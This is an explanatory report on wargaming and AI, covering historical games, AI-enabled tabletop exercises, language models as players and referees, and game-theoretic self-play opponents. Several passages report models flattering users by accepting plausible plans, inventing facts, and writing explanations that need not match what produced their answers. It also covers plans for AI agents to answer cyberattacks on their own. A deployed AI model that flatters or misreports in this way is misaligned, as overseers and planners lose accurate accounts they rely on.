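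The Hoover Institution has run a game of this kind about AI-enabled weapons. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) describes how 214 national security experts, working in teams, played the American side in a fictional crisis with China. The organisers varied what the teams knew about the weapon's accuracy and its crews' training, so they could compare teams in a way that was not possible with Proud Prophet. The researchers also gave the scenario to language models. But the design isolates only the factors that the organisers varied, and it cannot show how a cabinet would behave after months of relying on such a weapon.

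The Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, used a tabletop exercise to examine the risks of bringing AI into nuclear command. Rautenbach says this was not an experimental wargame, though he thinks it produced useful insights. RAND's exercises deal with a less familiar situation, in which a government must respond to the arrival of very capable AI. In one, Robot Insurgency, participants act as the US president's senior security advisers after damaging cyberattacks whose source is unclear. Exercises like these can show officials which questions they would face and which of those nobody has the authority to answer. They are poor evidence about what the AI would do, because the people who write the scenario decide that.

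The US Army invited 14 executives from companies including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and CrowdStrike to a half-day tabletop exercise at the Pentagon on 27 April 2026. In the scenario, set during a crisis in the Indo-Pacific, an adversary's AI attacked army networks and adapted to the defences faster than people could respond. The organisers asked for existing AI tools that would give the defenders a decisive advantage, according to the Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026).

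Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* reports that each executive suggested how to handle the attack, and officers and officials then asked questions. Nobody played out the attack step by step. The exercise was more a seminar than a wargame in the usual sense, because the participants did not have to deal with the consequences of their suggestions.

Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, drew 19 points from the exercise, none about a particular product. He thought the most important was that the army must decide how much risk to accept from AI agents. Brandon Pugh, the army's principal cyber adviser, suggested that it might accept more in wartime than in peace. By August the exercise had led to a programme called Project ARDIS. Pugh told a conference that his office had narrowed about 20 possible capabilities to three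 projects, according to AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*. One would let AI agents respond to attacks alongside a human operator, and perhaps later on their own.

That is a fast route from discussion to purchase, and the army did hear from people who deal with cyberattacks every day. But the exercise could not show that AI agents would defend a network better than the present staff, since nobody attacked one. Its scenario also assumed that human defenders were too slow, which made it hard for participants who accepted this to avoid recommending more freedom for machines. Some of the companies taking part sell such machines, so they had a commercial interest in that recommendation. Eubank's question about risk is probably a sounder result of the exercise than any judgment about which tools work.

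### Do games prepare people?

Most of the evidence that games can teach something about wars nobody has fought comes from players who later succeeded. Friedman (2018) argues in *Winning a Future War* that gaming made an enormous and perhaps decisive contribution to the US Navy's transformation between the wars. He cites Raymond Spruance, who specialized in cruisers yet commanded carriers well at Midway, and William Halsey, who arrived at the Naval War College in Newport as a destroyer officer and left wanting to train in aviation. But the same generation also took part in full-scale fleet exercises. The navy's War Plans Division also accepted only officers who had been through the games, so there is no obvious comparison group of similar American planners who had not played.

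Friedman offers the British as a comparison. In the 1930s, students at the Royal Naval College heard one lecture on naval aviation and played one game, at the end of their course. The Royal Navy's record in the air was not outstanding on the whole. The comparison is suggestive, but the Royal Air Force controlled Britain's carrier aircraft for most of the interwar period, which alone could explain much of the difference.

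On 2 December 1941, five days before Pearl Harbor, Nimitz told the graduating class that the college had "strengthened and regularized" its graduates' reasoning, so that they could work apart and still reach decisions that served a common plan. Hindsight is less of a concern here because he did not yet know how the war would go. But he was a former student giving a graduation speech, and he was praising the whole course, not only its games.

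Practitioners tend to defend games as experience rather than as forecasts. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Logel argues that the Newport games succeeded as experience and gave officers "habits of mind" for making decisions under uncertainty. This would explain how officers who had the wrong torpedo data could still fight well. Logel's claim is harder to check than Nimitz's later one, because a navy whose officers had excellent habits of mind could still lose to a larger fleet.

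Sponsors and organisers can spoil the experience as well as the data. Sims did so by inflating the power of British guns, and the controllers of Millennium Challenge did so by taking decisions away from Red. Logel, who served in the army for about 20 years, said in the seminar that he was astonished by naval officers' willingness to enter a game without knowing the outcome. In his experience, many army officers try to control the whole process. Anderson and Dilegge recommend making a major game part of a longer programme and never saying that a single game has validated anything, though they think a series of games can discredit a bad concept. The rule is sensible, but it relies on the sponsor's restraint. An independent umpire and a promise to publish Red's account would be harder to evade.

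Critics also object that players act more readily than real leaders. Players don't face the real consequences of ordering a strike, and organisers who have paid for three days of play want something to happen. Rautenbach replies that people in games behave more like their real counterparts than people answering surveys do. That may be right, but a survey is a low standard. Reid Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) is a better reply. Pauly studied the records of American political-military games from 1958 to 1972 and found that the players, many of them senior officials, were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. His finding does not show that they were as cautious as a president would be, and it is hard to reconcile with the ending of Proud Prophet.

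A war college could test the teaching claim more directly by randomly assigning half of a class to several weeks of games and the other half to the same hours of lectures and case studies. Both groups would then face a simulated crisis that was new to them, and examiners who did not know which officers had played the games would mark their decisions. The test would still measure performance in a game, and the examiners would not have seen the next war either, but it would remove the hindsight and selection that weaken the evidence from Newport.

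## What does an AI system do inside a wargame?

Language models can now play a side in a wargame, advise a player, referee the moves and write up the outcome. They do this quickly, but in the trials published so far, their typical fault was a well-written account that broke the rules, lost earlier information or was too optimistic about one side's plan. Connecting the model to a simulation removes some errors, mostly about distance, fuel and weapons, but does little to reduce errors about what a player meant or how people would react.

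In the two main designs, a language model either fills roles in the game or connects players to a combat simulation. IQT, a non-profit firm that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, built Snow Globe, in which language models can fill every role. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes a referee (the "control"), any number of players, and teams in which one player merges the others' answers into a joint reply. People can take over as players or as referee. The GenWar Lab at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland instead uses a language model as the interface to a combat simulation called AFSIM, the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration and Modeling. Players can give orders in plain English and see a result in about a minute, according to AFCEA's *Next-Gen Lab Uses Advanced AI and Wargaming To Evolve Warfighting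 Strategies*.

### What goes to the player

By day 20, the blockaded island has received 8 of the 20 tankers sent, so its tanks hold 260 units of fuel. The next turn covers five days, and the software first has to look up the state of the world. In a computed game, that state is a table of quantities and positions. In Snow Globe, it is a "history", a chronological list of the texts the players and the referee wrote.

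A text record of a game can include things a table's designer left no room for, such as an ally's vague promise, but a mistake in it looks like the rest of the text, and later turns build on it. Hogan and Brennen print part of a sample game in which two countries want to control a province called Tyriana. One AI player shortened the name to "Tyria", and the referee copied the mistake into the official result. This did no harm, but a wrong fuel figure could spread in the same way.

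Each AI player also receives a persona, a written description of whom it represents and what that person wants. In the Tyriana game, a "dove" persona put avoiding war first, and a "hawk" persona put national aims first, even if that meant war. Armed conflict broke out in 1 of 20 runs with two doves, in 4 of 20 with a dove facing a hawk, and in 14 of 20 with two hawks. Hogan and Brennen warn against trusting the exact frequencies. The runs still show that the instructions change how the model plays, which is what a designer wants, but they are weak evidence about real leaders because the hawks' instructions explicitly allowed for starting a war.

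The steering is also unreliable. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025), an article in a CIA journal, reports that Mistral 7B, a small model, often leaned towards diplomatic negotiation even when this did not fit its persona. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 studies of AI in wargames, warns that a few words in the instructions, such as "helpful assistant" or "skeptical critic", can change a model's behaviour significantly. An organiser could therefore get a desired result by rewording a role, without changing the scenario.

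A language model on its own retains nothing between requests, so the software has to send it the game's history again every turn. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the history outgrows the window, the software has to leave some of it out, and the model may then continue as though an early promise or loss had never happened. Models can also lose track of events in long texts that do fit.

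Players should not all have the same memory either. If the blockading admiral receives the same history as the island's government, the admiral will learn the convoy's route. To prevent this, Snow Globe can keep a separate, incomplete history for each player.

### Menus and free text

The designer of a wargame has to decide what counts as a move. Most earlier experiments with language models offered a fixed menu of moves. Hogan and Brennen count 7 types of move in one study, 27 in another, and 21 two-way choices in *Human vs. Machine*, which compared language models with 214 experts. These choices allow more than two million combinations, but players still cannot make a move that the designers left out.

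A menu suits an experiment because the organisers can count how many teams chose to fire on the convoy, and every option can have a ready-made effect in a simulation. But a menu also gives players ideas, since someone who would never have thought of mining the channel sees it as an option.

Free text is better than a menu for finding moves that nobody has considered. The island's player might send the next convoy at night, under a neutral flag, with foreign reporters on board. A designer probably wouldn't have put the reporters on a menu. But before anyone can compare this move with moves from other runs, somebody has to decide whether it was a precaution or a provocation, and two analysts may well disagree.

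Matlin and colleagues treat the referee's freedom as a separate choice from the player's, which gives four kinds of game:

| | Rules or a model bind the referee | The referee is free to judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Players choose from set moves** | Chess, the original *Kriegsspiel* | Early free *Kriegsspiel*, US Navy fleet exercises between the wars |
| **Players can propose anything** | *Diplomacy*, a board game with free negotiation but fixed types of orders | Seminar games, and matrix games, in which players argue over whether a move would work |

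Under this scheme, Snow Globe leaves both the players and the referee free, while GenWar lets players write what they like but uses a simulation to decide the result. Matlin and colleagues found that research has shifted sharply towards open-ended games, which they attribute to language models. They think games that leave both players and referee free are the best for exploring uncertainty and revealing assumptions, but also the riskiest to automate, especially when AI fills both roles and fewer people are watching.

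### From an order to an outcome

Snow Globe's referee collects the players' plans and is told to combine them into a cohesive narrative of, for example, the next month. Real crises also include events that no leader ordered, such as riots. Hogan and Brennen found that they could add "Include unexpected consequences" to the instruction to get such events.

They report that the referee commonly repeats itself from one turn to the next or attributes plans to players who never proposed them. In their sample game, the president of Azuristan offered investment and tax breaks to Tyriana, a province that Azuristan governs. The referee's account omits the offer, then reports that several Tyrianan leaders unexpectedly defected to Azuristan. The offer might have been the reason, but a player could not learn that from the account.

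A referee told to produce a coherent story may also accept any plan that sounds plausible. Language models tend to agree with their users, which Matlin and colleagues attribute to the later stages of training. They warn that this tendency can hide weaknesses in a strategy and confirm an organiser's assumptions. In the blockade, the referee might let the convoy through for a vivid paragraph about reporters on deck but not for a dull one with a better route. Human umpires can make the same mistake.

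Snow Globe's builders defend some of this invention, arguing that a model that never made anything up could not referee an open-ended game. Brennan and colleagues call the useful kind "hallucination with purpose". The defence is fair for an invented dock strike but not for an invented tanker, because the game needs some facts that the referee cannot rewrite. Those facts are safest outside the story, in a table or a simulation.

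A design like GenWar's does this by translating the order into simulator inputs. The convoy might become five tankers that leave at 10 p.m. on a northern route of 300 nautical miles at 12 knots. The simulator then moves the ships and calculates who detects and hits whom. By 8 a.m. the tankers have covered 120 miles, so they cannot reach port at dawn, even if the player wrote that they would. If two of them eventually arrive, the tanks hold 260 − 50 + 40 = 250 units at the end of the turn, whereas a referee that only writes prose could easily report that stocks had recovered.

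But suppose the simulator has no input for a ship's flag. The translation drops the neutral flag, the simulator treats the convoy like any other, and two tankers get through. The arithmetic is correct, but the game hasn't tested whether the blockaders would fire on a neutral ship, which is what the player wanted to find out. The simulator would also carry out a wrong order, for example if the language model had read "northern" as "southern". It cannot detect errors in its own attrition law or missile data either. If a language model turns the output back into prose, it can add new mistakes.

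In the laboratory's demonstration, the Blue team confirms its orders before the simulation runs. This step catches translation errors only if the team sees the actual inputs and a list of anything the software left out. A human referee could then rule on the flag while the simulator handles the missiles.

AFCEA contrasts GenWar's one minute with the months that traditional methods take, but Kelly Diaz, a programme manager at the laboratory, says that studies lasting three to twelve months offer a very different level of detail. She sees the tool's value in giving everyone a better-informed discussion. Her colleague Kevin Mather thinks the main benefit is being able to rewind the clock and try something else. But he finds it hard to say how well AI players can replicate a human colleague playing the adversary, and slightly harder to say how well they can replicate the adversary itself.

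### What the log is good for

Each turn ends with a record, which in Snow Globe is the game's history with that turn added. Afterwards an analyst can ask the referee questions, such as whether anyone consulted a lawyer. A language model writes these answers too, so the analyst should check them against the record. A good log also includes the exact instructions, the name and version of each model, and any human corrections, because without them nobody can tell why two runs differed.

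An AI player's explanation in the log is poor evidence of why it made a move. Matlin and colleagues point out that the reasoning a language model writes does not always match what produced its answer. If the AI admiral writes that it held fire out of respect for neutral shipping, an analyst could test this by rerunning the turn without the neutral flag.

### Trials at NATO and in army colleges

The NATO Joint Warfare Centre in Stavanger, Norway, tried AI in nearly every role at once in its Frontlines of Rasputitsa experiment on 28 November 2025. The centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) reports that AI first played a complete game alone. The story held together well, but there were "critical procedural failures". AI then helped human players, and was better at explaining the rules than at applying them accurately. When the centre rewrote the rules in a structured format and repeated the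 test, compliance with the rules and the clarity of rulings improved significantly. The paper gives no error counts, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. Still, the AI was better at narrative than at procedure, as one would expect of a system trained to continue text.

In the US Army War College's Taiwan game, instructors gave a language model both teams' plans, the scenario book and each team's private instructions. The model looked for points where the plans collided and recommended an outcome. When the plans led to large battles, the instructors decided the result themselves and the model filled in the losses. In one report, the losses of two Chinese amphibious brigades were about 70%, a figure the model added to the instructors' ruling rather than calculated.

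The US Army War College instructors had not told the model how to judge the plans. It considered how well each plan balanced risk against decisiveness, integrated different kinds of forces, and worked with allies. The instructors noticed that these criteria were close to their own curriculum, as might be expected, since they had loaded the course material into the model. This is convenient for teaching, but a referee that rewards textbook plans is less suited to a war the textbook's writers did not foresee. The government's software also kept freezing and losing information, so the instructors switched to commercial systems, often on their own paid subscriptions. The switch worried them because even an unclassified game can reveal how American officers think.

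The US Army Command and General Staff College tried a more structured design on 12 November 2025. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, written by some of the instructors and students involved, describes two groups of 16 officers planning a campaign in the Indo-Pacific. They entered each unit's phase, grid square, task and purpose in a spreadsheet. An AI agent with access to the scenario, military doctrine and tables of missile effectiveness replied with 800 to 1,200 words on what happened, including tables of losses. The officers played nine turns in under three hours, while groups without AI managed one or two.

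The officers also had to correct the agent repeatedly. It underestimated the enemy's missile salvoes and was too optimistic about losses. When the game exceeded the context window of 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), they had to remind the agent of the situation. Nine replies of 1,200 words would fill only about a tenth of that window, so the reference material probably took up much of the rest. But in the sixth turn, the agent spotted a coming fuel shortage at a staging base that the supply planners had missed.

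The comparison with the other groups is less solid than the turn counts suggest. At least three of the students who built the tool were in the groups that used it, and the article does not explain how it calculated that those groups identified 40% more risks and branches. It also equates the nine turns with 900 ordinary ones, because each included hundreds of random trials. But repeating a move with different luck does not add a new decision, and an error in the missile tables would affect every trial. The safer conclusion is that staff officers with structured inputs and a few hours of training can get through several times as many turns. That is still useful, particularly because Matlin and colleagues expected language models to help less in operational games than in strategic ones.

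Language models seem to do best with the writing that surrounds a game. *Effective and responsible use of large language models in strategic wargaming* (Meerveld et al., 2026) compared human and machine texts, with the help of wargaming experts, for various tasks in preparing and running games. The machine's text was as good as the human one or better wherever the two could be compared. This does not conflict with what NATO found, because writing a good scenario is a different skill from refereeing it.

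### Cheaper games and passive players

AI can save a lot of time in building and running a wargame. Hauck (2026) reports in *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* that the college's team built its game in little more than a week at no extra cost, using software the army already had. In less than a minute, Snow Globe can run a tabletop exercise that would take a small group of people 20 minutes or more, and it can use a small model that fits on a gaming laptop. The designers of an automated RAND wargame expected to spend most of 1984 building fewer than half a dozen models of how leaders escalate. A Snow Globe user can write a persona in a few sentences, though it will be far less detailed than those models.

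Cheaper games would let more people play, which is CSIS's main argument for using AI. They would also help colleges that lack experienced umpires. The Army War College wants a game that works for 400 students in 24 seminars, and it cannot easily find an expert umpire for each seminar.

Players and referees may stop thinking for themselves when they use an AI system. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a game at the Army War College in July 2025 in which a team asked an AI system for a plan almost as soon as the rules allowed it. The plan ignored limits on resources, and the team took half an hour to notice. Even then, one member defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." In another exercise that month, neither the students working on a response to a Chinese cyberattack nor the AI mentioned Taiwan.

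Wilcox and Metcalf conclude from the second case that such systems cannot reason about the unfamiliar. That is too strong, since the students also missed Taiwan and nobody would conclude that students cannot reason about the unfamiliar. Wilcox and Metcalf also call their own evidence anecdotal. The students in that exercise ended up with a much less aggressive policy than the AI had first recommended, so they had not simply deferred to it. The half hour lost to a bad plan is a more serious concern, because although students can absorb the delay, it would take up half the time of a staff with an hour to plan.

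Players' opinions are a poor guide to whether this is happening. In April 2025 six people played a Snow Globe game with AI assistants, and all who answered the survey afterwards agreed that their assistant "seemed accurate". Three-quarters, which must mean three of four respondents, said it had suggested a course of action they had not considered. But in the chat logs, Brennan and colleagues found that only one player, the one with the most experience writing instructions for AI, had asked the assistant for its sources and reasoning.

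Time pressure makes checking harder. The officers at the Command and General Staff College met for 60 to 90 seconds to validate each result. Reading 1,200 words takes most people about five minutes, so unless they had studied the text beforehand or divided it up, they could only have checked parts of it. They corrected some errors, but nobody counted the ones they missed.

Habits formed in a game could also carry over into war. Delaporte (2026), in *Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement*, sees a risk that users, particularly less experienced ones, will become dependent on AI. She also expects armed forces to train on the same systems that they then switch to live data. Officers who have learned to accept the software's answers in the classroom would then be using the same software in a war.

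Wilcox and Metcalf want planners to think about a problem before they put it to an AI system, and to see the system fail during their own training before they use it for real plans. A wargame's organiser can make the first a rule. The island's team would write down its convoy plan and how many tankers it expects to lose before seeing any suggestion from the AI, and the human referee would write down a provisional ruling before reading the model's. If players keep dropping their written plans for the AI's even when the AI's are worse, the organisers will know that the players have stopped checking its suggestions.

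## Can an AI opponent surprise a planner as a real enemy would?

An AI opponent can surprise a planner with an attack that the planner overlooked, if the game or simulation allows it. It is much less reliable at predicting what a particular government would do, because nobody can check before the war whether it portrays that government's leaders accurately. Researchers have built two kinds of opponent. Imitators try to act as a particular state, such as Russia, would, while searchers look for whatever beats the plan, whether or not any real enemy would think of it.

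Planners want such opponents partly to counter mirror-imaging, the habit of assuming that an enemy thinks as they do. The blockaded island's navy might leave its fuel depot unguarded because its own officers would never waste missiles on one. A red team of officers from the same staff college could easily assume the same.

### Ivan K and Sam 5

In the 1980s RAND built the Strategy Assessment System, an automated wargame of superpower conflict. Programs could replace any of the human teams. A Red Agent made decisions for the Soviet Union, a Blue Agent for the United States and a Green Agent for other countries, while a Force Agent worked out the results of combat. *A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games* (Davis, Bankes and Kahan, 1986) gave two practical reasons for automating the Soviet side. Few specialists could play the Soviet leadership, and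 an organiser who wanted to confront the Blue team with a certain kind of behaviour needed an opponent that behaved the same way every time.

The models of national leaders consisted of if-then rules, such as one that treated NATO mobilisation as a warning of conventional war in Europe. At each decision the program assessed the situation, adjusted its assumptions about the opponent, projected what would happen next, and chose objectives and a war plan. Analysts could read the rules, change them, and see an explanation of each decision. The system also had models of theatre commanders, which *Representing Operational Strategies and Command-Control in the RAND Strategy Assessment System (RSAS)* (Davis and Howe, 1990) calls "analytic war plans".

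Nobody knew how Soviet leaders would behave in a major war, so the RAND team allowed for several versions of them, each called an Ivan, and several American counterparts, each called a Sam. An analyst wrote a short character sketch, filled in a checklist of attitudes and drew decision trees before writing any rules. Ivan K was fairly aggressive and contemptuous of the United States. He would invade Iran if he saw an opportunity, but might settle for the north of the country to avoid fighting the Americans directly. He strongly wanted to avoid nuclear war, but would not shrink from one he thought inevitable. Sam 5 would fire a few nuclear weapons as a demonstration to restore deterrence, and would consider his strategy a failure if general tactical nuclear war followed.

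Kahan, Schwabe and Davis (1985), in *Characterizing the Temperaments of Red and Blue Agents*, added priorities to settle conflicts between a leader's attitudes. For example, an enemy might threaten a region that the leader has promised to defend. Keeping the promise might require nuclear weapons, while the leader's nuclear policy rules out using them first. The program tests a nuclear plan if the promise has the higher priority, but goes through every feasible conventional plan first if the policy does. An analyst could therefore create a much more dangerous opponent by changing one priority rating.

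Kahan and colleagues proposed to test a checklist by having a specialist write a character sketch from it, then comparing that sketch with the original. This test can show that the checklist preserved somebody's idea of a Soviet leader, but not that the idea was right. They did not claim that their models could predict reliably, and they conceded that a leader's health or hours of sleep might matter as much as any attitude on the list.

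Reviewers disagreed about Ivan K. One called him "mealy-mouthed" and unlike any Soviet leader the Americans would meet in a crisis, while others found him very realistic. Davis and colleagues took this as a reason to keep several Ivans. There had been very few superpower crises and no superpower war, so specialists on the subject had varied opinions, but none was a real expert. Davis and colleagues hoped that the models would usually do as well as human control teams and would help analysts see exactly where they disagreed.

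Rules like these could produce some surprises, because each side acted on its own view of the other, which might be mistaken, and because the interaction of hundreds of rules is hard to foresee. But the prototypes assumed a war that began with a Soviet invasion of Southwest Asia, so they were poorly suited to a Middle East war that drew in the superpowers on opposite sides of a local dispute.

### A language model as Russia

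A language model can play an opponent without anyone writing rules for its behaviour. In November 2025 the National Security Institute at George Mason University in Virginia had one play Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries. Wolfe (2026) describes the scenario in *Playing the Adversary*. A Russian drilling platform, escorted by the Northern Fleet, had anchored near Svalbard in Norway's exclusive economic zone, where Norway has the right to exploit resources. NATO had to decide whether this was a commercial venture or a military encroachment.

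The game had five turns, which covered roughly 24 hours in all according to Wolfe's main text, but roughly 24 hours each according to an appendix. Both sides made their opening moves at the same time and then responded to each other. The attachés had 30 minutes each turn to agree by majority on a response. If they failed, the alliance took no action, though individual countries could still act. An umpire checked the AI's moves for obvious errors but did not rewrite them.

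An off-the-shelf "ChatGPT 4.0" played Russia, with instructions from the institute. The instructions gave weights to President Putin's regime, the ministries and the intelligence services, and set a penalty for escalation that averaged the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. Each turn, the AI had to combine these into a single national decision.

The AI's decisions were coherent, and they divided the allies. It invented a plausible legal basis for Russia's presence, and the attachés had to debate how to rebut it. When Norway later tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard vessels to block the way, protested to the UN Security Council and banned exports of Arctic crude oil. It also staged footage that presented the boarding as aggression, and began underwater operations that Russia could deny. Some attachés wanted to keep up the pressure, while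 others urged restraint because they feared losing the public argument. Such a division can be as useful to the enemy as a military success when an alliance has half an hour to find a majority. Wolfe suggests using AI opponents to find where allies' interests diverge, which is probably the most promising use to come out of the game.

Four Russia specialists reviewed the game afterwards, and both they and the attachés found the opponent too rational. It never made a nuclear threat, used private contacts between heads of state, or reacted out of proportion to NATO's actions. It increased the pressure step by step, and some players thought it would have done so regardless of their moves. One specialist compared Russia's real approach to a repeated game of chicken. The AI's Russia also had no supply bottlenecks, no corruption and no officials who lied to their superiors.

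It also got some facts wrong. It declared a "Scientific Safety Zone" under the 1974 SOLAS convention on safety at sea, but the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention doesn't provide for one. It also offered Poland better terms for Russian liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not export to Poland.

The institute's instructions probably explain much of the AI's restraint. They penalised escalation and didn't describe Putin's appetite for risk or how he might react to humiliation. In the Snow Globe games, by contrast, pairs of AI players with hawkish instructions usually went to war. Wolfe also blames the models' training text, which may push them towards sensible, consensus-style answers. One game could not separate the two causes, but replaying the scenario without the penalty could help separate them.

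The players also had trouble working out what Russia wanted. At one point the AI proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment, which did not seem to serve any Russian aim. It had been instructed to give two or three sentences of "strategic rationale" and one line on each institution's view, so it mostly described what a move would accomplish, not why it had rejected the alternatives. An analyst puzzled by one of Ivan K's moves could have looked up the rule that produced it. Wolfe wants future AI opponents to list the options they rejected and explain why. That would give players and umpires more to examine, though the longer explanations might not be more accurate.

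Wolfe thinks the AI did well at creating the kind of dilemmas a human red team would create. No human red team played the same scenario, so the game cannot really support that comparison. A second group of attachés playing against a Russia run by people would have made the comparison possible.

The institute's test of the AI also favours familiar behaviour, because the attachés and specialists assessed whether it acted in recognisably Russian ways. This is a sensible test of an imitator, but a real Russian government that did something unprecedented might fail it. Wolfe's proposed remedy, which includes building in sensitivity to humiliation and a taste for brinkmanship, has a similar weakness. It would bring the AI closer to the specialists' picture of Putin, including any mistakes in it. RAND's approach seems safer. The institute could play the scenario against a cautious Russia, a reckless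 one and one that misreads NATO's intentions, and prefer a response that does reasonably well against all three.

### Learning by self-play

A searcher does not need a theory of how the Kremlin thinks. It usually relies on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score, and adjusts itself to favor actions that scored well. In self-play, the opponent is another copy of the program, so the two sides improve together. The program needs no examples of good play, so it can find attacks that neither side's doctrine contains.

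However, simple self-play can keep cycling through the same strategies. Suppose Blue has one brigade, which can guard either the north or the south coast of an island, and Red can attack either coast. The invented numbers below are Blue's chances of holding the island.

| | Red attacks north | Red attacks south |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Blue guards north** | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| **Blue guards south** | 0.3 | 0.8 |

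If Blue always guards the north, Red learns to attack the south. Blue then learns to guard the south, Red switches to the north, Blue follows, and the cycle repeats. Both programs keep learning, but neither finds a plan that is safe against the other.

Blue does better by choosing at random and hiding its choice. If Blue guards the north with probability *p*, its chance of holding is 0.9*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) = 0.3 + 0.6*p* when Red attacks the north, and 0.2*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*) = 0.8 − 0.6*p* when Red attacks the south. Both equal 0.55 when *p* is 5/12. If Blue guarded the north more often, Red could attack the south and push Blue's chance below 0.55.

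By the same reasoning, Red should attack each coast half the time. Neither side can then gain by changing its own plan alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Blue's chance is then 0.55, the value of the game. If Red could see where the brigade was, Blue's best choice would be to guard the south, and its chance would fall to 0.3.

### Adding one attack at a time

The double-oracle algorithm, which H. Brendan McMahan and colleagues published in 2003, looks for such an equilibrium without listing every plan at the start. *Self-Play PSRO* (2022) gives the steps. Each side begins with a few plans. The algorithm works out the equilibrium for those plans, then uses a procedure called an oracle to search all possible plans for each side's best reply to the other side's equilibrium mixture. It adds the replies to each side's plans and repeats the process. In the pseudocode in *Anytime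 PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022), it stops when neither side has a new best reply.

With only the four plans in the table, the game is worth 0.55 to Blue. Red's oracle finds an attack on the fuel supply that leaves Blue with a 0.40 chance of holding, no matter which coast it guards. That is better for Red than 0.55, so the algorithm adds the attack to the game. Red's best plan is then always to attack the fuel, and the game's value to Blue falls to 0.40.

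In the next round, Blue's oracle finds guarding the fuel as a reply. This guard gives a 0.9 chance against the fuel attack but only 0.5 against an attack on either coast, so Blue had no reason to use it before.

| | Red attacks north | Red attacks south | Red attacks fuel |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Blue guards north** | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| **Blue guards south** | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| **Blue guards fuel** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

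Blue should now guard the north with probability 10/33, the south with probability 14/33 and the fuel with probability 9/33. Against an attack on the north, Blue holds with probability (10 × 0.9 + 14 × 0.3 + 9 × 0.5) / 33, or about 0.54, and the figure is the same for the other two attacks. Red's best mixture is to attack each coast five times in eleven and the fuel once in eleven. If there are no other plans to find, the algorithm stops here.

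Blue's chance of holding is almost back to the original 0.55, but that first figure was too high. If Blue had gone to war without considering its fuel supply, an enemy who noticed the gap could have cut its chance to 0.40. The new guard also helps a commander who cannot hide the brigade, because Blue still has at least a 0.5 chance of holding even if Red sees the brigade.

A realistic scenario has far too many plans to compare one by one. A method called policy-space response oracles (PSRO) therefore uses reinforcement learning to find a good reply, then fills in the table by playing each side's learned policies against the other's. *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games* (2023) credits PSRO with some of the best performances in complex games, including the video game *StarCraft II* and the board game *Stratego*. Researchers are still working on the method,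 for example in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026).

The exact version of the algorithm must eventually stop, because there are finitely many plans and each round adds at least one. That may still take too long for a staff in a hurry, since a plan with ten successive decisions and four options for each has 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, versions. In practice the algorithm often stops early, but not always, and *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) covers the worst cases.

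PSRO's learning step also needs a lot of data and may not find a good reply, especially in complex tasks, according to *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022). Suppose the program learned only a clumsy version of the fuel attack, which left Blue with a chance of 0.6. The attack would look worse for Red than the two it already had, and Blue's plan would still appear to be worth 0.55.

### Faults in the simulator

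An oracle scores plans in the simulator, so it cannot distinguish a weakness in Blue's defences from a mistake in the software. Suppose the programmers forgot that crews at the depot can repair a burst pipe, and that Blue's real chance against the fuel attack is 0.7, not 0.40. The search has then raised a false alarm. This does little harm here, because Blue can still count on about 0.54 instead of 0.55 if it adopts the mixture with the fuel guard. An engineer who asks how the attack works would also have a good chance of finding the mistake.

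Mistakes in Blue's favour are more dangerous. Suppose the simulator lets the brigade at the depot reach either coast instantly, so that guarding the fuel scores 0.9 against all three attacks. Blue's oracle will choose that plan every time, with an estimated 90% chance of holding. A real enemy would attack one of the coasts, and Blue's chance would be 50%. The surplus missile interceptors in Millennium Challenge also made Blue's defences look stronger than they were. People are less likely to investigate good news than bad, so staff should examine the plans a search recommends to their own side at least as closely as the attacks it finds for the enemy.

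Self-play, like a sweep, cannot reveal an attack on a fuel supply that the simulator leaves out. A human red team might still ask about the fuel, or a language model's output might mention it, because neither is limited to the simulator's options. Programmers could then add the fuel depot to the simulator and use self-play to search for ways an enemy might exploit it. This is better than expecting one kind of AI opponent to do both jobs, though it still depends on somebody raising the right question.

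The calculation also assumes that Red cares only about preventing Blue from holding the island. A real enemy may need the fuel depot intact for its own forces. Davis and colleagues accepted that, for many purposes, planners should prepare for the worst an enemy could do and not try to guess what it is likely to do. But they warned that a competitor who always looks to the worst case can end up paralysed, and that a planner who refuses to model the enemy's behaviour still relies on an implicit model, which may well be wrong. They also recognised the danger of trusting a guess about the enemy's intentions, and gave the example of Stalin, who misjudged Hitler's before the German invasion of 1941.

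How much Blue must give up for a precaution can help the staff decide between these approaches. If a few guards and a spare pump would defeat the fuel attack, Blue should probably provide them even if every Ivan in the collection would attack a coast. If the precaution means taking the brigade away from the coasts, the staff have a stronger reason to ask whether the enemy would attack the fuel.

### Marines against the machine

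A tournament at the US Marine Corps University should provide some evidence on how well people cope with an AI opponent that searches for strategies. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Marines announced the event in October 2026. The AI, from the company Strategy Robot, uses computational game theory to generate courses of action and adapt them during play, and the Marines stress that it is not scripted. These descriptions come from the organisers, and it is unclear from them whether the AI uses a double-oracle method.

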